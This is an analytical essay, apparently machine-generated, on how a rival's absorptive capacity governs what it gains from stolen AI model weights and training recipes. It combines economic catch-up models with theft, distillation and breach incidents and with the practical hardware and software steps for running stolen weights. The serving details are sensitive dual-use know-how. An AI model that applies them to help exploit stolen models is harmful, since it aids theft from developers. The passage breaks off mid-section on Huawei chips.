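# Absorptive capacity and a rival's ability to exploit stolen AI knowledge

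## Stolen weights, stolen recipes and the skill to use them

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. It depends largely on what the organisation already knows about the field, which lets it understand something new. Economists developed the idea to explain why firms that do their own research also get more out of other people's, and it applies equally to knowledge that a firm or a government has stolen.

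The two main things a thief can steal from an AI developer are model weights and training recipes. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which the developer stores as files. A training recipe is the methods, settings, data choices and code the developer used to produce the model. A thief who copies the weights can use the model with suitable hardware and modest skill, but one who copies only the recipe still needs chips, data, time and staff who understand the instructions.

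The same theft can therefore help one rival greatly and be useless to another, so any estimate of the damage has to start with who the thief is. Suppose a criminal gang and a company that already trains large models each obtain the design documents for a leading model. The gang can do little with them except sell them. The company's engineers will recognise most of what they read, notice the few choices that differ from their own, and test those first.

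### How developers make a model, and what a thief could take

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with more than 100 contributing experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The money pays for data, specialised labour and computing power ("compute"), in proportions that vary by stage of development.

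The AI model being built is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. After an enormous number of adjustments, the weights store what the model has learned from its examples.

Staff begin by collecting text, images and other data, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. A thief could take the bulky datasets or the compact rules that staff used to choose and clean them.

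The next stage is pretraining, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. The recipe for this stage covers the network's design, the mixture of data, the settings that govern how fast the weights change, and the code that coordinates the chips. Developers make these choices using validation experiments, which are smaller training runs, often with one component changed, that test whether a technique works before anyone pays for a full run. The notes from those experiments, including the failures, are also worth stealing. Weights from partway through training are worth stealing too, because they form a weaker model that the thief can keep training.

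Post-training turns the base model into something useful. It needs less computing power than pretraining but much more labour. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on chosen examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. They alternate such training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Bengio and colleagues note that recent capability gains have increasingly come from this stage and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A thief might want the example sets, reward schemes and tests from this stage.

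Last, the developer serves the model, which means running it on hardware to answer requests (also called inference). The developer also adds filters, search tools and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and act in several steps. A thief starts to benefit from stolen weights at this stage. Serving requires its own know-how, because a large model must run across many chips at once and a system that reasons at length before answering uses more computing power on every request.

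Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have gained through experience and not written down, so a rival gets it mainly by hiring those people or persuading them to talk. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) listed it with weights, algorithms and chips among the things China may want to steal. He drew a comparison with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on computer chips. These machines are difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. Lohn added that the protection this gives is weakening, because companies that hand work over to AI agents are putting their staff's experience into digital form, where a hacker can copy it.

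### What a thief gains from each asset

In July 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of how to protect the know-how behind AI models. Its authors, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, work with a smaller unit than the recipe. An algorithmic insight is a single technique or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems, and a recipe contains many. They sort insights into three categories:

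- Pretraining and training-time insights improve a model before or during its main training. The transformer, the network design on which most leading models rest, belongs here, as do new ways of cleaning data at scale. These insights have brought large and lasting gains, and many people on a research team usually need to know them.
- Post-training insights raise the abilities of a base model, typically at low cost. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its further training.
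- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. They include quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and the design of scaffolding.

In the RAND account, stolen weights give a thief an immediate capability to run the model, fine-tune it and extract value from it without further research and development. A stolen insight improves every model its holder trains from then on and can be adapted to different hardware and later designs, but it doesn't supply a model. If a rival had obtained the core of RLHF before its inventors published it, the rival would have had no new model to run, but each model it trained afterward would have been markedly more usable. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

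They add that a stolen recipe has value only for an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though others might sell it to someone better equipped or use part of it to close a specific gap. The value of a stolen insight therefore depends much more on the thief's absorptive capacity than the value of a weight file does.

RAND's example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, suggests how much "enough" may mean. According to public reports, DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget, which RAND attributes partly to the company's algorithms. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments on design and data, and analysts have estimated the company's total hardware spending at well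 over $500 million. A thief with $5.6 million and the recipe would still have lacked the organisation that produced the final run.

The condition matters more for some of the three categories than for others. Post-training and inference methods are relatively cheap and simple to apply, and small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen a model whose weights are already public. Training-time insights are useful only to someone who trains large models. A weak rival may therefore be able to use part of a stolen recipe.

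The value of a stolen insight depends partly on its transferability and its shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other model families, hardware, tasks or kinds of data. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or others discover it independently, which can be weeks or years. Weights also have a shelf life, though RAND applies the term only to insights. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adversaries who stole weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for the strongest Chinese developers, since Lohn told the commission that Chinese models have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year. A stolen model would then save a fast follower, meaning a developer with its own skilled staff that reproduces leading advances some months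 later, roughly those six months, plus whatever its engineers could learn from studying it. The estimate of years fits a rival that could not have built such a model itself.

The rate of progress in methods gives a rough idea of what insights are worth in aggregate. According to the RAND study, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival whose methods were two years out of date would therefore be three halvings behind. If it obtained and mastered everything that others had worked out in the meantime, it could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the compute. A rival with little experience of training models would master less and so gain much less.

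Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the impact of stealing any particular insight. They scanned the literature and asked 20 experts how thieves might get at insights and which defences would help. Their account of what a thief could do afterwards is argued rather than drawn from this evidence. The argument is sensible, but it separates weights from insights more sharply than the facts allow. The claim that a thief could use stolen weights "without further research and development" overlooks the engineering needed to serve a very large model. They also acknowledge in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, which a skilled thief could exploit and an unskilled one would miss.

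Smaller secrets are also harder to protect. An entire training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it hard to steal, but the idea of the transformer could be leaked in a phone call. RAND researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard.

### The public record

The public record is a poor guide to how often thieves have taken a model's weights. Spies have good reason to keep a theft secret, and the victim may never notice it. The law doesn't require much disclosure either. Lohn described the reporting duties in the California and New York statutes on AI developers as generic.

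Know-how has leaked, once by accident. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released some 500,000 lines of source code for its programming agent, Claude Code, through a packaging error. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports the release. The code was scaffolding, so readers learned about the agent's design but did not get a model. Lohn observed that Chinese readers would have noticed a subroutine in the code that Anthropic was using to poison models that try to copy its product.

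Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is the best-documented way in which rivals have taken capability from American developers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said this had significantly shortened development and cut its cost. They also named DeepSeek's V3 among the models trained this way, which makes the company weaker evidence of what clever algorithms can do alone. A firm can distill a model without stealing its weights or recipe, but it must be able to train a model on the outputs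 it collects, which all six firms were already doing.

Intruders reached some model weights in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches. A financially motivated criminal group carried out the first, which the company discovered on October 6, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). In the second, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider and on October 24 used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. The company's investigation found that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) described the incomplete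 models as the unfinished model weights of a few customers and counted them among the stolen data. Neither account names the models or says whether anyone has run them.

The group was probably after access tokens rather than the weights. 杨 describes the attack as "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal the access tokens for a company's AI services and resell them on underground markets. Greig cites investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant who have seen such attacks run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. A stolen login takes even less skill to exploit than a weight file, because the victim keeps running the model and paying for the hardware.

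## How economists model the use of outside knowledge

Economists long assumed that leaked knowledge cost its receivers nothing. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that information is so intangible that no legal protection can make it fully private, and that anyone who puts it to productive use reveals at least part of it. A firm that expects its findings to leak will do less research, because its competitors can use the results without paying for them.

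Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, agreed that knowledge leaks but argued that competitors must invest to learn from it. In their account, a firm's research produces discoveries and also makes the firm better at understanding other people's discoveries. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they traced this second effect to how individuals learn. People store new information by linking it to concepts they already have, so those who know more about a field learn more from the same lesson. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

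An organisation also has to pass knowledge around internally. Some firms rely on a "gatekeeper", a person who follows outside work and explains it to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warn that even a good gatekeeper is not enough if colleagues lack the background to follow the explanation. An intelligence service that hands stolen documents to a laboratory faces much the same problem, since the laboratory's staff need the background to understand them.

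### The knowledge equation

In the 1989 model, a firm's stock of technical knowledge grows in each period by an amount z:

z = M + γ(θ · ΣMⱼ + T)

Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates the equation and defines the terms as follows:

- M is the firm's own investment in research.
- ΣMⱼ is the total research of the other firms in the industry.
- θ is the fraction of that research that leaks out, from 0 (perfect secrecy) to 1 (everything escapes).
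- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the work of universities and government laboratories.
- γ is the fraction of all this available knowledge that the firm can assimilate and exploit, again from 0 to 1. It is the firm's absorptive capacity.

The firm's own research appears twice, as M and inside γ, which rises with M at a diminishing rate. γ also depends on the difficulty of learning, written β here. The harder outside knowledge is to learn, the smaller the fraction of it that a firm with a given amount of research can use.

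Because γ multiplies everything in the brackets, a firm with no absorptive capacity learns only from its own research, however much its rivals leak. In the original model, the fraction θ describes a whole industry and reflects how well patents and secrecy work. A theft is a special case in which θ jumps for one thief and one victim. It doesn't change γ, because having the files doesn't change how much research the thief has done. However, files with good explanatory notes may be easier to learn from, which lowers β.

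Because the model multiplies absorptive capacity by outside knowledge, each additional researcher who can understand leaked knowledge becomes more valuable as more of it leaks. Cohen and Levinthal showed that leaks may therefore encourage research in an industry, contrary to the traditional result that they discourage it. A government with a steady supply of stolen AI knowledge would have a stronger reason to build up its own laboratories.

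In the original model, leaked knowledge reaches every firm without searching. Dreyfus dropped this assumption and let firms spend money on search, which includes reading rivals' publications and taking their products apart. He found that search and research are complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on the other. Espionage is an expensive kind of search, so the same reasoning suggests that it is worth most to a country whose engineers can use what the spies bring back.

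### What makes outside knowledge hard to use

According to Cohen and Levinthal, knowledge is harder to absorb when it is complex, when nobody has written it down, or when its producers did not aim it at the learner's needs. They also say that a field is harder to enter when its findings build on earlier ones, and that keeping up with a fast-moving field takes a larger staff.

They also describe a limiting case in which a firm can assimilate outside knowledge without specialised expertise, so its own research has no effect on its absorptive capacity. Leahy and Neary's *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (2007) adds the opposite extreme, in which absorption is impossible however much research the firm does. Research improves learning only between these extremes, and at either one its only effect is to produce discoveries.

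Using stolen model weights takes little effort, since a thief needs only modest skill to run them. Cohen and Levinthal argued that an innovation fully built into capital equipment spreads faster than one that requires expertise from its users. Weights resemble such equipment, though someone still has to operate them.

A training recipe has every feature on their list that makes outside knowledge hard to use. It is complex and tailored to its developer's own chips, data and software. Each version assumes familiarity with earlier ones, the field moves fast, and part of the know-how is tacit.

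### A worked example

Cohen and Levinthal specified how γ generally behaves but not its exact formula. One formula with roughly the right shape is γ = M/(M + β). It is only illustrative and not based on AI data, but it makes the difference between the two assets easy to compute.

Suppose that a victim has put 500 units of research into an asset and that two thieves each steal all of it, so θ = 1. There are no other rivals and no outside knowledge, so T = 0. One thief has done 100 units of research and the other has done 5. The amount each gets from the theft is γ × 500:

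| Difficulty of learning (β) | Thief with M = 100 | Thief with M = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no expertise needed) | 500 | 500 |
| 1 (a little expertise) | 495 | 417 |
| 100 (a training recipe) | 250 | 24 |

At β = 100 the stronger thief's capacity is 100/200, or a half. The weaker thief's is 5/105, or just under 5 per cent. The two hold identical files, and one gets about ten times as much out of them. At β = 0 the gap disappears. Weights probably belong near the second row, since running a large model takes some skill. (A "unit" here measures usable results. A thief who gets 500 units from a weight file can use the victim's work without understanding it.)

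The pattern also holds under the exponential form that Dreyfus uses, γ = 1 − e^(−M/β). At β = 100, the stronger thief gets about 316 units and the weaker one about 24.

The weaker thief does better in proportion to its own research. Its 24 units are nearly five times what it produced itself, while the stronger thief's 250 are only two and a half times. But the equation simply adds up knowledge, as if any quantity were useful. A training run works only if nearly all its parts are in place, so a thief with a twentieth of the recipe may produce no model at all.

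The calculation also leaves out overlap. A developer with 100 units of research has probably already discovered some of what it steals, and the duplicates add nothing. The figure of 250 is therefore too high for a thief who works on the same problems as the victim, and the error grows as their research becomes more similar.

Leahy and Neary object to the 1989 model on two other grounds. One is that a firm's capacity depends only on its own research, not on how much there is to absorb. If the victim's research doubled to 1,000 units, the weak thief would get 48 units instead of 24, even though the same handful of people would have to read twice as many documents. Kamien and Zang (2000) proposed a formula that avoids this. With their measure of difficulty set at one half, doubling the stolen research yields only about 41 per cent more usable knowledge.

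The other objection is to the 1989 model's assumption that a little extra research adds more to a firm's capacity when the knowledge is harder to learn. Leahy and Neary find this plausible when difficulty is low but not when learning is close to impossible, because a little more research then achieves nothing. The illustrative formula avoids this problem. For the thief with 5 units of research, one more unit is most useful when β is 5 and becomes less useful as β rises further.

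### The test on American manufacturers

Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on 1,719 business units from 318 firms in 151 lines of business. They took data on sales and research spending for 1975 to 1977 from the US Federal Trade Commission. To measure the knowledge available to each industry, they used a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how much various sciences and outside sources mattered to technical progress in their line of business.

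They had no direct measure of absorptive capacity or of how difficult learning was, so they reasoned that if research helps firms learn, firms should respond to more outside knowledge by spending more on research. The response should be stronger where learning is harder. Their stand-in for difficulty was how closely outside knowledge is aimed at a firm's needs. They treated basic sciences such as physics as harder to learn from than applied ones such as metallurgy, and they ranked universities as the least targeted source, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers.

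The results largely fit the predictions. Firms spent more on research when basic science was more relevant to their industry, but not when applied science was. In one of the three estimation methods, the coefficient was 0.189 for the relevance of a basic science and −0.080 for that of an applied science, and the difference was statistically significant in all three. The four outside sources ranked in the predicted order, although only some of the gaps between them were significant.

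Computer science was the exception among the applied fields, because its effect on research spending resembled that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that its rapid progress over the previous two decades had made it hard to keep up with. If they were right, this finding is the most relevant to AI, where progress is now much faster.

They also looked for industries in which leaks increased research on balance. They had enough data to examine four industry groups separately and found the effect in chemicals and electrical equipment, though it fell just short of significance under one method.

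The test's outcome variable is research spending, so it shows that firms spend as if research helped them learn, but not that the firms that spent more learned more. An industry that depends on basic science might spend heavily on research for other reasons, and the controls for demand and for the age of an industry's plant may not capture all of them. These firms also got the knowledge by ordinary routes, whereas a rival with a stolen document has no supplier's engineer to answer questions.

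*Mapping the two faces of R&D*, a later study by Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, followed industries in twelve OECD countries and found that research spending mattered both for innovation and for catching up with the technological leaders. Education and skills also mattered a lot, while trade had only a small effect. Leahy and Neary cite a study by Blomström and Kokko (1998), who found that local firms learned most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them was smallest. The model predicts this pattern, but a small gap could also reflect good management or good schools. The records of East Germany's industrial spies offer a closer test for stolen knowledge.

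### Lockout

Absorptive capacity accumulates, so a firm that already knows a field can keep up at modest cost, but if it stops investing, each later step costs more. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout," a firm that stops building its capacity in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge in that field, however valuable.

A firm without expertise in a technology may never acquire it, for two reasons. It doesn't recognise early signs that the technology is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest. If it does eventually notice, its neglect has made the expertise more expensive to acquire, and the investment may no longer be worthwhile. Even a rational firm can end up in this position. When calculators changed from electromechanical to electronic parts, for instance, a number of manufacturers left the industry.

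A thief also has to recognise which knowledge is valuable. One with little expertise may not know which of ten thousand files to take, or may pass over a short note about data filtering and take a large, useless archive. Buying stolen secrets is no easier. Cohen and Levinthal observe that in markets for information generally, the less informed party can't judge what it is buying, and the better informed party has an interest in exploiting that.

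A firm can partly make up for a lack of absorptive capacity by hiring, though Cohen and Levinthal point out that newcomers take time to become useful because much of what makes a laboratory function is specific to it. They note that firms also gain absorptive capacity from manufacturing, since people who run a process learn to see how outside ideas could improve it. A rival that runs a stolen model for a year might similarly learn a good deal about serving and fine-tuning, but it would learn much less about pretraining, which it would not have done.

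### How quickly a follower catches up

The knowledge equation covers a single period, so it doesn't show how far behind a follower stays as the frontier moves. For that, economists use an older model by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps (1966), who wanted to explain how education speeds the spread of technology. Let A be the follower's level of technology and T the frontier's (a different T from the one in the knowledge equation). Then:

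growth rate of A = Φ · (T − A)/A

Φ is the catch-up rate, the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes per unit of time. It depends on the follower's skills, so it plays a similar role to γ. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) uses a version with a second term for the follower's own innovation. Setting that term to zero gives the equation above.

Suppose the frontier grows at a steady rate g. A follower that is far behind grows faster than the frontier, and one that is very close grows more slowly, so the follower settles at a distance where both grow at g. Putting g on the left of the equation gives T/A = 1 + g/Φ. The time since the frontier was at the follower's present level is then:

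lag = ln(1 + g/Φ)/g

If the frontier improves threefold every year, which is close to the pace of algorithmic progress that the RAND study reported, then g = ln 3, or about 1.1. A quick follower with Φ = 2g then trails by about 4.4 months, and a slow one with Φ = g/2 trails by 12 months. Lohn said Chinese models have tended to trail American ones by half a year, which would correspond to a Φ of about 1.4g.

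Now suppose that a theft lifts both followers to the frontier overnight. Write a for the ratio A/T. The equation becomes da/dt = Φ − (Φ + g)a, and any departure from the settled value of a shrinks at the rate Φ + g. The theft gives a temporary advantage:

| | Quick follower (Φ = 2g) | Slow follower (Φ = g/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lag | 4.4 months | 12 months |
| Lag just after the theft | 0 | 0 |
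| Lag six months later | 3.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Lag a year later | 4.2 months | 8.4 months |
| Time for half the gain in a to fade | 2.5 months | 5 months |

The slow follower gains more, and keeps the gain for longer, because it started further behind. But the calculation assumes that each follower can build on what it stole, which is doubtful for a weak thief that has only the model's weights. If a thief keeps running the stolen model without improving it, its lag grows by a month every month. The quick follower would then be better off with its own work after 4.4 months, and the slow follower after a year.

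A stolen recipe has a lasting effect on a follower's lag only if it changes Φ, the follower's catch-up rate. If the slow follower learned enough from the recipe to raise Φ from g/2 to 2g, its lag would settle at 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it never stole again. Working methods, such as ways of testing ideas with few resources, are the part of a recipe most likely to raise Φ. Frequent theft can have a similar effect while it continues, since each new theft comes before the benefit of the last has faded.

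If the frontier improved sixfold a year and the quick follower's Φ stayed the same, the follower's lag would shrink slightly, from 4.4 months to 4.0. But the frontier would be 1.8 times as advanced as the follower, up from 1.5 times, because each month of lag would represent more progress.

### Followers that never catch up

In the Nelson-Phelps model, every follower with some skill eventually grows as fast as the frontier, because the further it falls behind, the larger the gap becomes relative to its own technology level, and the faster it grows. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the "advantage of backwardness". The prediction seems too optimistic for a country with almost no engineers.

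Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel studied a variant in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2005) in which a large gap also makes copying harder. They multiply the catch-up term by A/T, so that, leaving out the follower's own innovation:

growth rate of A = Φ · (T − A)/T

The fraction (T − A)/T can never exceed 1, so the follower can never grow faster than Φ. If Φ is greater than g, the follower still settles at a fixed lag, which is 7.6 months instead of 4.4 when Φ = 2g. If Φ is less than g, the follower falls further behind every year. Since Φ depends on skill, this happens to any follower below a minimum level of skill.

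In this variant, the same slow follower, with Φ = g/2, improves its technology at most 1.7-fold a year while the frontier's triples. If a theft lifted it to the frontier, it would be about 10 months behind after one year and nearly 18 months behind after two, and the gap would keep growing without limit. If the frontier accelerates, g rises and so does the minimum skill, so a follower could fall below the minimum without becoming any less competent.

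Aghion and Jaravel connect this result to Cohen and Levinthal's work and cite a model by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2005) in which a more backward country needs more skilled workers to catch up. They conclude that laggards may never converge without policies that build absorptive capacity, and that countries could end up in roughly two groups, one near the frontier and one far from it. They also argue that when a firm's capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may not increase its incentive to build capacity.

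The illustrative formula for γ implies instead that the weak thief has the greater reason to invest. With β at 100, one extra unit of research brings the weak thief about 4.5 more units of stolen knowledge and the strong thief only 1.25. Which view is right depends on whether the first few researchers are useful by themselves. If a laboratory needs fifty specialists before it can train anything large, the return on the first five is close to zero, and Aghion and Jaravel's pessimism is justified. This assumption seems more realistic for recipes, so the Benhabib-Spiegel equation seems the better guide to them. For weights, being far behind is no great handicap, and the Nelson-Phelps equation is more accurate, at least for the capability that the thief can use.

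### Refinements and the problem of measurement

Shaker Zahra and Gerard George, in *Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension* (2002), divided absorptive capacity into four stages: acquiring outside knowledge, assimilating it, transforming it by combining it with existing knowledge, and exploiting it. They called the first two "potential" capacity and the last two "realised" capacity. A thief who has acquired knowledge must still assimilate, transform and exploit it. Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin (2007) objected that the scheme left out the first step in Cohen and Levinthal's account, recognising which knowledge is valuable. They also argued that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, needed when new knowledge doesn't fit what an organisation already believes.

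Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin (1998) argued that a firm may learn easily from one partner and badly from another, depending on how similar the two are, so no single number describes its absorptive capacity. Savin and Egbetokun's (2013) *Emergence of Innovation Networks from R&D Cooperation with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity* builds this idea into a simulation of cooperating firms. Each firm divides its research budget between making its own discoveries and learning to use other people's, and what it can absorb depends on how different it is from its partner. The most useful partner is similar enough to understand but different enough to offer something new. By the same reasoning, the rival best able to understand stolen AI knowledge may also find the least new in it.

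Research spending, the most common measure of absorptive capacity, has drawn steady criticism. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022), a study of firms in a catching-up economy, found that established firms with no research spending still gained from other firms' knowledge, both inside and outside their own industry. Established firms that did research gained only from knowledge within their industry. The study attributes the gains of the firms without research to capacity they had built up in other ways, which a measure based on research spending would have scored at zero.

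*The Capacity to Innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018) pooled earlier studies and found that absorptive capacity strongly predicts innovation. The link was stronger in studies that measured capacity with surveys than in studies that used archival figures such as spending. Surveys may capture something that spending figures miss, or managers of successful firms may rate their own firms generously.

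Defenders of the original approach can reply that Cohen and Levinthal treated capacity as a by-product of research and named production experience and staff training as other sources, so they never equated it with research spending. Spending is still informative, since *Mapping the two faces of R&D* found that it predicts catching up in a broad set of industries. The criticism matters most when someone uses spending to rank individual firms, as an assessment of possible thieves would have to do.

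Economists have begun to apply the concept of absorptive capacity to AI. *The network advantage* (2026) examines how Chinese firms' AI patenting benefits from scientific research in other regions. It attributes greater absorptive capacity to privately owned firms and finds that they turn this research into local innovation more consistently than foreign-owned firms do. But ownership is a crude indicator, and patent counts are weak evidence of whether a firm could carry out a large training run. More direct indicators of whether a thief could use a stolen training recipe would be the largest model it has trained itself and how many of the people who trained that model still work there.

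## What it takes to run stolen weights

In the worked example, stolen weights were relatively easy to exploit, so even a thief that did little research of its own got most of the victim's 500 units. How easy they are in practice depends on the work needed to get useful answers from the copied file. The thief has to know the model's architecture (the design of the network) and load the weights into serving software. It needs enough accelerators (specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, that run AI models) to hold the model. It also needs the prompts and tools that make up the scaffolding.

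Most of the public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A stolen model will be at least as hard to serve as an open one of similar size and design, because developers of open models also publish the architecture and often help outsiders get the model running.

### From the file to the first answer

A weight file consists of large arrays of numbers with labels and dimensions. To use them, software must also know the order of the calculations and how to convert text into numbers and back. Open-weight developers publish this information in a small configuration file and some sample code. A thief with only the arrays would have to work out much of it from the labels and dimensions, which takes someone who has built or modified such models. A thief who also has the victim's serving code doesn't have this problem. *An Approach to Technical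 AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, advises developers to protect the architecture along with the weights, although it considers the finished weights the most likely immediate target.

The serving software is free. Two open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, split a model across chips and process many requests together. They are good enough that DeepSeek built its internal engine on vLLM. If the software already supports a model's architecture, an ordinary systems administrator could run the model. A guide by vLLM (2026) gives a single command that starts DeepSeek's V3.2 on two accelerators. A new architecture is harder. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, vLLM's developers had to write new code for managing memory and combining operations on the chip to support the model's unusual method of handling long texts.

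The last step is setting up the scaffolding, the software that recognises and carries out a model's requests to search the web or run programs. The model writes these requests in a format it learned in training. NVIDIA supplies ready-made components that handle them for V4. For a closed model, the thief would have to write these components, or adapt open-source ones and accept some loss of performance. The 500,000 lines of Claude Code that Anthropic accidentally released give an idea of how much of this software a leading developer writes.

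### The memory arithmetic

Accelerators work fastest when the whole model sits in their own memory. A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights) takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), if each parameter occupies one byte. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 GB of memory, and 1,000 divided by 288 is about 3.5, so the model needs at least four of them. The number changes with the precision at which the developer stores the weights:

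| Bytes per parameter | Size of a trillion-parameter model | Fewest 288 GB accelerators | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 7 | 16 GB |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 4 | 152 GB |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 2 | 76 GB |

Some of the leftover memory is unavailable because serving software usually keeps a reserve. Yu (2026, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*) set the software to use 92 per cent of each chip's memory. At that setting, four B300s provide 1,060 GB, which leaves only 60 GB after loading the weights at one byte each.

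That remainder has to hold the model's working memory, the intermediate results it stores for each token to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the length of each text and the number of simultaneous requests. For V4-Pro, the larger V4 model with 1.6 trillion parameters, NVIDIA's instructions for servers with the older H200 chip cap each request at 86,016 tokens, though the model can handle a million. For a later version of the model, NVIDIA describes a set-up with room for about 3.1 million tokens, or three full-length requests, and warns that at that length the first word of the answer takes minutes to appear.

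V4-Pro stores its weights in a mixture of half-byte and one-byte formats, so it needs three to six B300s. A standard server with eight can therefore hold one of the largest models whose sizes are published. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford such a server, and a thief willing to use a smaller model needs less hardware. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported running the smaller V4 model, which has 284 billion parameters, on a single desktop machine. With some custom software, the setup worked for one person but slowed down quickly when several requests arrived together.

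### How soon outsiders served DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, and outside engineers could run it on Nvidia chips that day. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested V4-Pro for SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. They found that vLLM and SGLang both supported the model immediately and that most advertised set-ups worked without major problems.

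In the same tests, V4-Pro also ran on a less familiar chip, AMD's MI355X accelerator. It initially produced one or two tokens per second for each user, far slower than people read. The chip's software couldn't use the half-byte format in which DeepSeek had published the weights, so testers had to run a larger version. AMD's engineers made the model more than 100 times faster in 26 days, mainly by replacing general-purpose code with code written for the chip. Few thieves could assemble a team like that, but any thief can download most of the improvements because they were added to the public software.

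Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had a more worrying failure, because it produced corrupted text for more than a week without crashing. The code was written for a network dimension of 4,096, but in V4-Pro that dimension is 7,168. A safety check rejected the mismatch at first. Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of adding support for the larger size, and the program then ran on its default settings. If Nvidia's engineers could make this mistake with a published architecture, a thief guessing at an unpublished one could make several. The thief could compare its model's scores with the victim's published results, but it couldn't locate the error from a low score.

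After the first day, later work mostly made V4-Pro cheaper to run. PyTorch, the open-source project whose tools underlie much AI software, reports that output per accelerator on Nvidia's GB300 systems rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second between April and June. Shan and colleagues estimate that tuning took thousands of engineering hours across the industry. A thief who skipped it would have needed about five times the hardware for the same output. That would matter very little to a group with ten users, but it would be a serious problem for a company with millions of customers.

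Day-one support makes the work look easier than it was, because some outsiders had a head start. In LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), the group behind SGLang announced launch-day software built for V4's architecture. That suggests its engineers knew the design before the release, an advantage a thief's engineers would not have.

The closest public parallel to moving a closed model onto someone else's hardware is at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported on January 30, 2025, that OpenAI and Microsoft would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that OpenAI's o3 was running there. Those seven months included moving the machine to a classified network, so they are a poor guide to how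 long the installation itself took. The case shows that a closed model can run outside its developer's data centres, but Los Alamos had OpenAI's help and a machine with 2,560 Nvidia superchips.

### Serving on Huawei chips

American export controls restrict China's supply of Nvidia chips, so a Chinese thief may have to use domestic ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. In early 2025, relying on them was a serious handicap. Shan and colleagues recall that when DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, only Nvidia's software could run them on the first day. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that other chips had typically taken months longer to run new models.

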